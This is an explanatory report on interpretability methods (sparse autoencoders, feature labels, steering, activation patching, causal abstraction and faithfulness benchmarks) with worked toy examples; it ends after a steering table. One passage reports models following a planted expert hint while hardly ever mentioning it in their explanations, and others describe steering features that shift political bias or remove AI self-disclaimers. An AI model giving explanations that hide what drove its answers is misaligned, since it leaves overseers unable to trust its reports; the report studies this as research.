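# Whether interpretability summaries must resemble the internal mechanisms they describe

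## What is an interpretability summary, and what would it mean for it to match a mechanism?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Those rules are contained in millions or billions of learned numbers that no person can simply read. Researchers have therefore built tools that summarize some part of the network's inner workings, such as by labeling one internal component "plural nouns", highlighting the influential pixels in a picture, or describing in a few lines of English what the network is representing at a given moment. In this report, "interpretability summary" means any such output.

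People use interpretability summaries for practical work. They pick a component by its label and turn it up to change how a chatbot writes (steering), search the labels for signs of behaviour the developer did not intend (auditing), or watch chosen components while the model runs (monitoring). Any summary leaves out nearly everything about the network. It is less clear whether what it keeps has to correspond to how the network produces its behaviour for the summary to be useful in this work.

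### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the state of the computation for one token is a list of numbers called the activation. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all add to one running vector, the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the vector leaving a layer as the vector that entered it, plus the output of the layer's attention module (which moves information between tokens), plus the output of its multi-layer perceptron (which works on each token separately). At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Researchers can intervene easily by adding another vector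 to this sum, because later layers can process it like any other.

The single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because one number is often high for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more things to represent than numbers to represent them with, and so stores them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. A feature is one such direction, or one unit of a learned dictionary of directions, treated as a single item that the model represents. The survey defines the term more strictly, requiring a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect behaviour that involves it. Everyday usage is looser and covers whatever an extraction method returns. The looser sense suits the present question better because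 it leaves open whether a feature affects behaviour.

The most common extraction method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on activations collected from the first. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + b′

Here h is the activation, and z is a much longer list with one entry per feature. ReLU turns negative entries into zeros, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

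‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, weighted by a constant λ, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from only a few active features. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the columns of D, without making z any sparser.

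That objective has no term for meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss would be just as low if no human could make sense of the directions. Many of them are active on recognisable kinds of text, but someone has to identify and describe that text after training.

### Labels, attributions and descriptions

A feature label is a short phrase stating what a feature stands for. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to make one. The pipeline runs a large dataset through the model, records how active the feature is on each text, picks the texts where it is most active (often with a few from lower down the range), and prompts another language model to describe the feature from those texts. For example, the prompt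 in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents on which the feature is active, with markers around the tokens where it is active, and ten on which it is not. The model must return a concise phrase for the property that the first ten have and the second ten lack.

All of this evidence comes from the input side, so the labelling model gets no information about how the feature affects later layers or the text that the model being studied goes on to write. The evidence also depends on the dataset, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that different collections of text can produce inconsistent labels for the same feature.

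An attribution summary states which inputs or internal parts contributed to an output. The oldest form is the heat map. For an image classifier, a program computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels accordingly. Such a map may show that the model relied on a dog's ear without showing how the model represents or uses the ear. Other attribution summaries are rankings of words, or graphs that link internal features to one another and to the answer. One such graph, for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, leads through a feature labelled "Texas" to the answer "Austin".

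The newest summaries are descriptions in words. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few phrases about it. Natural language autoencoders train such a verbalizer together with a second model, which is trained to reconstruct the activation from the text. Confabulation is a particular worry because the description reads like a report, and a specific false claim in it can look the same as a true one.

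### How researchers change a model from the inside

To find out what a feature does, one has to change it. In steering, the experimenter adds the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + c·w

The vector w is the feature's column of the decoder, scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c suppresses it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a toolkit built on sparse autoencoders, gives the same formula with different letters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, apply it at every token in both the prompt and the generated text.

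The strength c has to be judged relative to the length of a model's activations, which varies greatly between models. At the layers these two researchers steered, the average length was about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model. A strength of 10 is substantial in the Llama model but almost negligible in the Qwen model, so they tried strengths only up to 10 on Llama and up to 1,000 on Qwen.

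Researchers also often use ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component or feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another. Mueller (2024) gives a grammatical example in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A researcher runs a model on "The managers" and stores a component's value, then runs the model on "The manager" with that value inserted and checks whether the prediction moves from "is" towards "are".

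### Activation, effect and mechanism

A summary can correctly describe when a part of the model is active. The label "dog" matches a feature in activation if the feature is active on text about dogs and inactive on other text. The labelling procedure is designed to produce this kind of match, and we can check it by observation alone.

A summary can also match a mechanism in effect, meaning that it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the part of the model it describes. This match can fail even when the match in activation is good. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a feature that is most active on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it pushes the model towards words about war. The two are related (trade wars, bidding wars), but a user who knew only what activates the feature would be surprised by the effect of amplifying it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov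 (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary" but fails to steer the text in any sensible way; at high strength the model just repeats "school". Another feature makes the model write fluently about hair, though the tokens that most activate it don't overlap with the words it promotes.

Finally, a summary can match the model's mechanism, meaning that it correctly describes which parts of the model produce the behaviour and how they affect one another. The Dallas graph aims at this kind of match by representing the model as reaching "Austin" by way of "Texas", although a model could in principle have stored the pairing of Dallas and Austin directly.

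Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why evidence for one kind of match does not establish the next. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. One can then read refusal off that layer, but the layer may not cause refusal, because an earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both. If an experimenter changes those activations and the refusal rate changes, that establishes an effect under the conditions tested. It does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's refusals). By the paper's account, the usual evidence for a feature label, that the label predicts when the feature is active on new text, is the first and weakest of these kinds.

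A summary can also match a mechanism only partly. Two common tests are necessity (the behaviour disappears when the parts are removed) and sufficiency (the behaviour occurs when only those parts work normally). Barez and colleagues report that the sets of parts researchers identify rarely pass both tests while staying small, and that they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

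### Faithful, plausible and useful

Other terms describe the quality of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made two of them precise. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. We can also call an explanation useful if it helps someone do a stated task better.

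Jacovi and Goldberg invent an example in which explanations are useful but not faithful. A system shows users a heat map over the words of a text. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions, even though every map is false about which words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that good performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness, because any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance.

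A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do real damage. For example, a judge might consult a model that predicts reoffending and mistake its explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A full printout of a network's arithmetic, by contrast, is perfectly faithful but neither convincing nor helpful.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of the same separation. It studies classifiers whose training includes pressure on their explanations. One training objective made the classifiers more robust to a change in a misleading shortcut in the data, but could also lower the measured fidelity of the explanations to the model. Neither robustness nor plausibility was a reliable guide to fidelity.

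*EIS II*, an essay from a series on interpretability for engineers, argues that every tool should be judged by what it helps people do. It supports this with a parable about an image classifier that labelled black people as gorillas. One researcher works out a detailed account of the neurons involved, but an edit based on it makes the model classify gorillas as humans. Another finds very few images of black people in the training data and mostly fixes the problem by adding more. But the first researcher's account was mistaken, so the parable cannot show that a correct one would have been unhelpful.

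*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition provides a test for faithfulness, but it also makes faithfulness a kind of usefulness, so an explanation that helps with prediction could never be found unfaithful. That is reason enough to prefer Jacovi and Goldberg's separation of faithfulness from usefulness here.

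They also recommended that faithfulness no longer be treated as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it approximates the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They wanted a way to call an explanation faithful enough for a purpose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one candidate. An attribution is faithful relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance if it predicts the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance. To meet the definition's validity condition, the model's training must also have covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

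### A network with three units

A toy example shows why the choice of interventions matters. A network has three internal units, h1, h2 and h3, which all equal 1 on text about dogs and 0 on all other text. The output is the larger of h2 and h3, and it measures how strongly the network's generated text focuses on dogs.

| Text | Change | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about dogs | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
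| Not about dogs | raise h1 to 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Not about dogs | raise h2 to 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 |
| About dogs | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| About dogs | raise h2 to 3 | 1, 3, 1 | 3 |
| About dogs | set h2 to 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| About dogs | set h2 and h3 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The label "dog" fits all three units perfectly, so any score that compares labels with activations would rate them alike. Real labels also repeat in this way. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that of 722 features experts had labeled by hand, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other. The experts labeled 101 of them "plural nouns". Pooling two models may have inflated these figures, but labels also repeat within each model.

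The unit h1 detects dog text exactly as well as h2, but it has no effect on the model's output. Someone who steers with h1 because of its label will therefore get no result, however high the setting.

The summary "h2 makes the model talk about dogs" is true of every experiment that raises h2. But setting h2 to 0 on dog text changes nothing, because h3 still supplies a 1. The summary is therefore useful to someone who wants to add the behaviour, but it would mislead someone trying to remove it.

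Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks arrive together. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so neither throw counts as a cause under the simple test of whether the effect would have happened without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's remedy, which is to hold part of the situation fixed while testing the rest. If h3 is held at 0, removing h2 takes the output from 1 to 0. Mueller advises both removing a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not. Injecting h2 raises the output but removing it does not lower it, which strongly suggests that something else can do the same job. Injecting h3 alone also raises the output, so the same test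 finds the second unit. To confirm that only these two units keep the output up on dog text, one has to remove both at once.

It is uncertain how often large language models behave like this. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in one, and that components' contributions usually add up, so removing any of them has some visible effect. Researchers had already documented a related phenomenon, preemption, in which a backup component takes over only once the main one is removed.

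More recently, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found something closer to the toy case in the small Qwen model. Suppressing any one of three features, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three at once could preserve the sentence structure but replace the content with placeholders. Because suppressing three features distorts the activations more than suppressing one, the researchers also tried random directions that distorted them by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs under joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 under random directions. The parallel is imperfect, since subtracting a large fixed vector is a cruder operation than setting a unit to zero, and the detector found no placeholder text in most of the joint-suppression outputs. Still, the result suggests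 that tests on single features can miss the combined effect of a group.

The toy network also shows that behaviour alone cannot determine the mechanism. A network whose output was h2, or the average of all three units, would give the same output as this one on every text. This contradicts an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list among those behind existing tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does not solve the problem either, because on natural text h2 never equals 3 and never differs from h3. Every intervention that could distinguish the candidate mechanisms puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, if the training used only natural text.

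An account that matches the mechanism (the output is the larger of h2 and h3, and h1 does not affect it) predicts every row of the table. It also takes the most work to obtain of the three, and someone who only wants to detect dog text can do without it. Someone who wants the network to talk about dogs more needs to know what raising h2 does, and someone who wants to guarantee that it never mentions dogs needs to know about h3. Evaluating an interpretability summary therefore means asking whether it matches the model in activation, effect or mechanism, and which kind of match the intended use requires.

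## How are labels and attributions tested against the model?

Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to rank the claims that tests of a summary can support. The lowest rung is association, or whether two things occur together, and the next is intervention, or what happens on average when an experimenter changes something. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns one particular run: given the model's actual answer to a prompt, what would it have answered if one activation had been different? Researchers often word their claims a rung higher than their evidence supports. In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, language models compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper reports a patching experiment and then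 describes a component as "encoding" something, or a set of components as "the" circuit. If conventional phrases like these count as harmless, the figure falls to 47%. The study measured wording, so it does not show that half of the findings are wrong.

### Predicting when a feature is active

Simulation scoring, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tests how well a label predicts a feature's activations. A language model receives the label and a text and estimates how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation r between the estimated and true activations.

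Suppose a feature labelled "legal contracts" has true activations of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 6 on five tokens, and the scoring model predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 and 5. Both lists have an average of 2. Multiplying the paired deviations from that average and adding them up gives 30, and the squared deviations add up to 32 for the true values and 30 for the predicted ones, so

r = 30 / √(32 × 30) ≈ 0.97

OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons of the small model GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

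Detection scoring is cheaper than simulation scoring because the scoring model reads whole passages and only has to judge whether the feature is active somewhere in each. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of scoring 100,000 features with one open model at $588 for detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. Across 81 labels, the two methods matched human ratings about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation. A third method, fuzzing, had the highest correlation, at 0.69. It marks some tokens in each passage, and the scoring model judges whether the feature is active on them.

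A label's score depends on which passages are used to test it. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it predicts the right token every time on passages where the feature is active. Only passages such as "the bus stop", where the feature is inactive, expose the error. Detection includes such passages, but simulation scoring has traditionally left them out, so it favours broad labels. Near misses are the most informative passages, but random sampling seldom finds them. *Case Study*, a validity checklist for SAE features, suggests testing a "deception" label on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals. It also warns against using the most active texts as evidence for a label, since the label came from those texts.

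These scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the labelling model or the wording of the label. Average scores barely changed. On one small model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, where 0.5 is chance. But the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores under one random draw overlapped with the top ten under another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, despite its agreement with human ratings, was unreliable under every change. An average over many features may therefore be fairly stable, but someone who picks the best-labelled feature to steer with is choosing partly by chance.

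Even a perfect, fully repeatable score would measure only how well the label matches the neuron's activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" fits equally well whether the neuron causes later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

### Changing the feature or the parts

Suppose an experimenter steers with the "legal contracts" feature, and words about contracts rise from 2 per thousand to 5 per thousand. Adding a random direction of the same length instead has the same effect. The label therefore fails this test, although it passed the first with a correlation of 0.97. The experimenter needs the random direction for comparison because the increase alone would have seemed to support the label. The feature may be inert, like unit h1 in the three-unit network.

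Paulo and colleagues turn this kind of experiment into an intervention score:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

The model under study continues each prompt twice, once with the feature changed and once without. A scoring model reads each continuation and estimates how probable the label is as a description of it. The score is high if the label is much more probable for the continuation with the changed feature than for the other.

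A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, an effect that is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, measured as the average KL divergence of the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values. Labels for a trained SAE scored higher than labels for a randomly initialised one, and higher than real labels shuffled among features, as they should if the score is meaningful. But these labels were written from the features' effects, so a good score for them doesn't show that the usual kind of label, written from the texts that activate a feature, would also score well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels of the usual kind by intervention and found that even the highest-confidence labels had little or no causal efficacy.

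Attribution summaries need a different measure, because they name parts of the model and not a topic. The usual approach is to keep the named parts running normally, ablate or patch everything else, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Let m be the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit, meaning a set of parts and the connections between them, is

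f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" is the model with every part patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything patched and 2 for the circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75.

A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out parts that push towards the wrong name. Whether that is good depends on what the user wants, so Mueller and colleagues report two numbers, each taken over many circuit sizes. The area under the curve of f is larger for circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 is smaller for circuits that behave like the model, faults included, so an auditor who wants to know why a model fails needs this second number.

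The result also depends on which values replace the original activations. Zeros and averages can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Activations from another prompt avoid this for each part individually, but the choice of prompt then determines what the experiment tests. If the second prompt replaces "Mary" with a random name, the experiment tests how the model distinguishes "Mary" from that name rather than from "John". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, recommends correlational methods that need little compute for finding candidate parts and interventions for definitive claims, but notes that patching can introduce its own artifacts.

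A successful patch also leaves open whether other parts would do as well, as h3 does for h2 in the three-unit network.

### One run of the model

Reaching the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder means answering a counterfactual question about a particular run. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output on that run if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to infer from the observed run any hidden factors that shaped it, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the middle step.

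That seems too strict for a neural network. The weights and the prompt determine the whole computation, apart from random sampling, which an experimenter can hold fixed. There are no other hidden factors, so rerunning the prompt with the new activation gives the output that the original run would have had with that activation. It is much harder to test a counterfactual about the concept, such as whether the model would have answered "Rome" if only the landmark it represented had been different. The two activations may differ in more than the landmark, and the patch replaces the whole activation.

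### Swapping one variable at a time

Testing an account of the mechanism requires separating its variables from everything else in the activation. Causal abstraction is the main theory of how to do this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the account as a small causal model, with a few named variables and rules connecting them. An alignment pairs each variable with some part of the network. The account is a correct abstraction if changing a variable in the small model always has the same result as making the matching change in the network. A single mismatch is a counterexample, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates.

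The matching changes are called interchange interventions. Mueller and colleagues give an example from two-digit addition. The account is that the network adds the units, stores whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens. The test of the carry variable goes as follows:

1. Choose a base prompt, "17+25=", and a source prompt, "30+47=".
2. Run the small model on the source and note the carry. It is 0, because 0 + 7 is less than 10.
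3. Run the small model on the base with the carry fixed at 0. It gives 32 instead of 42.
4. Run the network on the source and store the features aligned with the carry.
5. Run the network on the base with the stored features put in, and check whether it also gives 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (pairs with the same output) / (all pairs tested)

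*Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the measure to the language model Alpaca, describes it as a graded measure of abstraction. If the base and source are always the same prompt, a swap changes nothing and the measure tests only for agreement in behaviour.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show how much the swaps can add. Their tiny network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

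h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The proposed account is that h1 stores p, h2 stores q, and the output is true when both are. If the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 0, then copying h1 from the source to the base should make both variables true. But the network then computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 disagree with the account, so the account is 81.25% accurate even though the network's behaviour is perfect. A single training step aimed at one such mismatch raised the account's accuracy to 100% and left the network's behaviour unchanged.

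The same test on the three-unit network shows why an accuracy figure needs a baseline. Let the base and source each be either about dogs or not, which makes four pairs. The account "the output equals h2" is 75% accurate. It fails only when h2 = 0 is put into dog text, where the output should fall to 0 but h3 keeps it at 1. The account "the output equals h1" is still 50% accurate, even though h1 does not affect the output, because the base and source match in half the pairs, so the swap changes nothing.

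Prompt pairs are more useful when rival accounts imply different outputs for them. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues use source prompts that differ from the base question in both the position of the right answer and the letters beside the options. If the swapped features hold the answer's position, the network should give the letter at that position in the base question. If they hold the answer's letter, it should give the letter from the source.

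High accuracy on a swap test still has limits as evidence for an account. Mueller and colleagues drop every prompt that the model gets wrong, so their test doesn't cover how the model makes mistakes. A high score also doesn't rule out a different account that would score as well. Researchers often have to search for the alignment, too. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns which directions in an activation to swap by maximising agreement with the account, and a flexible search can produce agreement through directions that the model does not normally use. Finally, swaps, like steering, can put the network in a state that no input produces, because values that each occur on some input may never occur together. In the "p and q" network, for example, no input gives h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.5.

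### Controls, and results that would refute a claim

Each of these tests can give a good score for an uninteresting reason. The controls below each remove one such reason.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A baseline that sees only the input text | The summary repeats what anyone could infer from the prompt |
| Labels shuffled among features | Almost any label would have scored as well |
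| A random direction of equal size | Any disturbance this large has the same effect |
| A direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure produced the effect, whatever the concept |
| Other parts of the same kind and importance | The model needs parts like these for everything it does |
| Held-out prompts | The summary fits only the examples it came from |
| A network with random weights | The method finds readable structure in anything |

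Tests of a tool that reads activations can easily omit the text-only baseline, a program that sees only the prompt. If the tool reports that the user is asking about French cooking, the baseline could probably report the same. The tool has revealed something about the model's internal state only to the extent that it does better than the baseline.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a case in which a random direction was too weak a control. The experiment added a hint to multiple-choice questions, a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert. The question was whether the computation that wrote the explanation still used the hint.

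In the most promising model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the hint almost perfectly (R² of 0.95). In all three repetitions, intervening on this direction affected the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry, which would usually count as a positive result. But the result failed another control. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in exactly the same way to scrambled hint labels, which could carry no information about which option the expert had named, and this direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

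Eftekharizadeh's proposed standard is to count only the excess:

specificity = effect of the tested intervention − effect of the matched control

The matched control should go through the same procedure as the real intervention, but without targeting the variable being tested. Researchers must also report the actual size of the edits. Directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes, because swapping the part of an activation that lies along a direction changes more when activations vary more along it. This problem made the one result that passed, in a fourth model, harder to interpret. The standard also requires researchers to choose the layer and the decision rule before seeing any outcome of the final test, and to run that test only once, so that they can't keep trying layers until one works.

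The conclusion to draw from a failed control depends on the claim. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint is "not established", because the explanation might draw on it through an untested route. That caution suits a claim that some route exists. A label used for steering implies a narrower prediction, such as that raising this feature at this strength will produce more text about contracts, and a fair test can refute it. *Case Study* recommends stating in advance what result would refute a claim. The claim that a feature represents "deception" would fail if steering did not increase deceptive output, or if a second SAE trained from a different random start contained no similar feature. *Case Study* says most papers state no such condition.

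### Benchmarks in 2026

MIB is the broadest shared test of whether methods find the right parts of a model. It covers four tasks and has two tracks, one for circuits and one for variables such as the carry in addition. Final scores come from a private test set. For the Mary and John task, this set uses names and objects that are absent from the public data, so a method cannot succeed by fitting particular names.

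On the circuit track, the best methods estimate the effect of patching each connection without patching the connections one by one. For the Mary and John task, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 was 0.01 to 0.04 for the best general method, depending on the model, and about 0.7 for random circuits. On harder science questions, the best result was 0.18.

These figures measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, but a circuit can do that without containing the right connections. To check the connections directly, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. The best method distinguished the circuit's connections from the others with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Patching every connection separately, which measures each effect exactly, scored only 0.28. They suggest that patching was given too few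 examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when several connections change together.

On the variable track, DAS did best overall, and SAE features did no better than the raw activation values. At its best layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 94 to 99% for the answer to easy science questions, but for the carry in addition it reached only 35% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. The textbook method of addition is at most a partial account of how these models add. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on MIB, reports that methods that look for non-linear encodings substantially improved results on this track.

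AxBench scores steering, which can work even if the account of the mechanism is wrong. None of these benchmarks scores explanations of what each part of a circuit does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduced what it describes as the first benchmark for AI agents that write such explanations. The benchmark uses InterpBench models.

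## Does a feature's label predict what happens when the feature is steered?

People who steer a model usually pick a feature by its label, although the label describes only the text on which the feature is active. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether such labels also predict a neuron's effects. They used labels that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, as part of OpenAI's labelling project.

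They first tested whether labels predicted activation on new sentences, using a sample of 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the phrases on which the neuron was active. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

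The researchers tested whether changing the labelled neurons changes the model's answers, using prompts whose answer depends on the concept in the label. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made similar swaps in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except when the labels were about numbers, where they did better than chance. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones were active on the concept changed the answers far more often than either group.

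Activation therefore helped predict effects here, and much of the problem was that the labels described the activation badly. Single neurons were also too small a unit, since the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, so the researchers measured bias only within it.

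Some labels predicted the effect well. Turning up the feature labeled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up "left-wing political ideologies" reduced them by 47%. Other labels gave the right topic but not the direction of the effect. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10%, although a user might expect the label to mean less bias. It also increased the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active on text about age. The abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, a larger effect than that of a feature specifically about immigration (3.9%).

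These side effects may not all come from the features. In preliminary tests, Anthropic found that changing the prompt had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering, so the model may connect these topics whether it is prompted or steered.

### Wrong labels, and features that read without writing

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's early steering demonstrations on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers. One feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee" but activates on the letters "coff" wherever they occur. When a prompt describes five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continues with "coffin", but it writes "casket" when the feature is suppressed.

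The effect fits the feature's activations exactly, so a label that described them correctly would have predicted it. A user who wanted to stop a model from discussing coffee would still not expect it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to produce more accurate labels from human judgements. They took Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for features of the model Gemma 2 that were active in most posts with a given tag and in few others. They then amplified these features and had GPT-4o rate whether the topic appeared in the model's answers. *Steering LLMs?* describes the features as "surprisingly causal of their identified labels", even when they were selected by activation alone. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one separately, so the result applies to unusually clear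 features under favourable conditions.

Even a perfect description of when a feature activates can fail to predict the effect of steering it, because later layers may barely respond to the direction that steering adds, as with unit h1 in the three-unit network. Arad and colleagues concluded that a feature's activations on input text do little to predict which features steer well. One of the Llama features, labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", is active on "Racing Pigeon", but amplifying it at strengths of 2, 5 and 10 makes the model give the American robin as its example of a bird each time.

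Arad's conclusion and the Stack Exchange result are compatible if the clearest topic features usually affect the model's output as well as respond to its input, and most other features do not do both.

Labels are usually written from the texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the labelling model evidence about the feature's effects on output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to score output tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The other amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more probable. The researchers tested whether each label predicted which texts activate the feature, and whether it fitted what the language model writes when the feature is amplified. Labels written from effects did better on the second test than the usual labels. Labels that combined both kinds of effect evidence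 with activating texts did best on both tests.

The effect-based label was often a more abstract version of the usual one. For those features, a user who reads the usual label has the right general subject but may expect something too specific. For some other features, the two labels together gave a meaning that neither gave alone.

### The same feature at different strengths

A label can also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed this with a feature of a small Qwen model. They had labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each question at five steering strengths.

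| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

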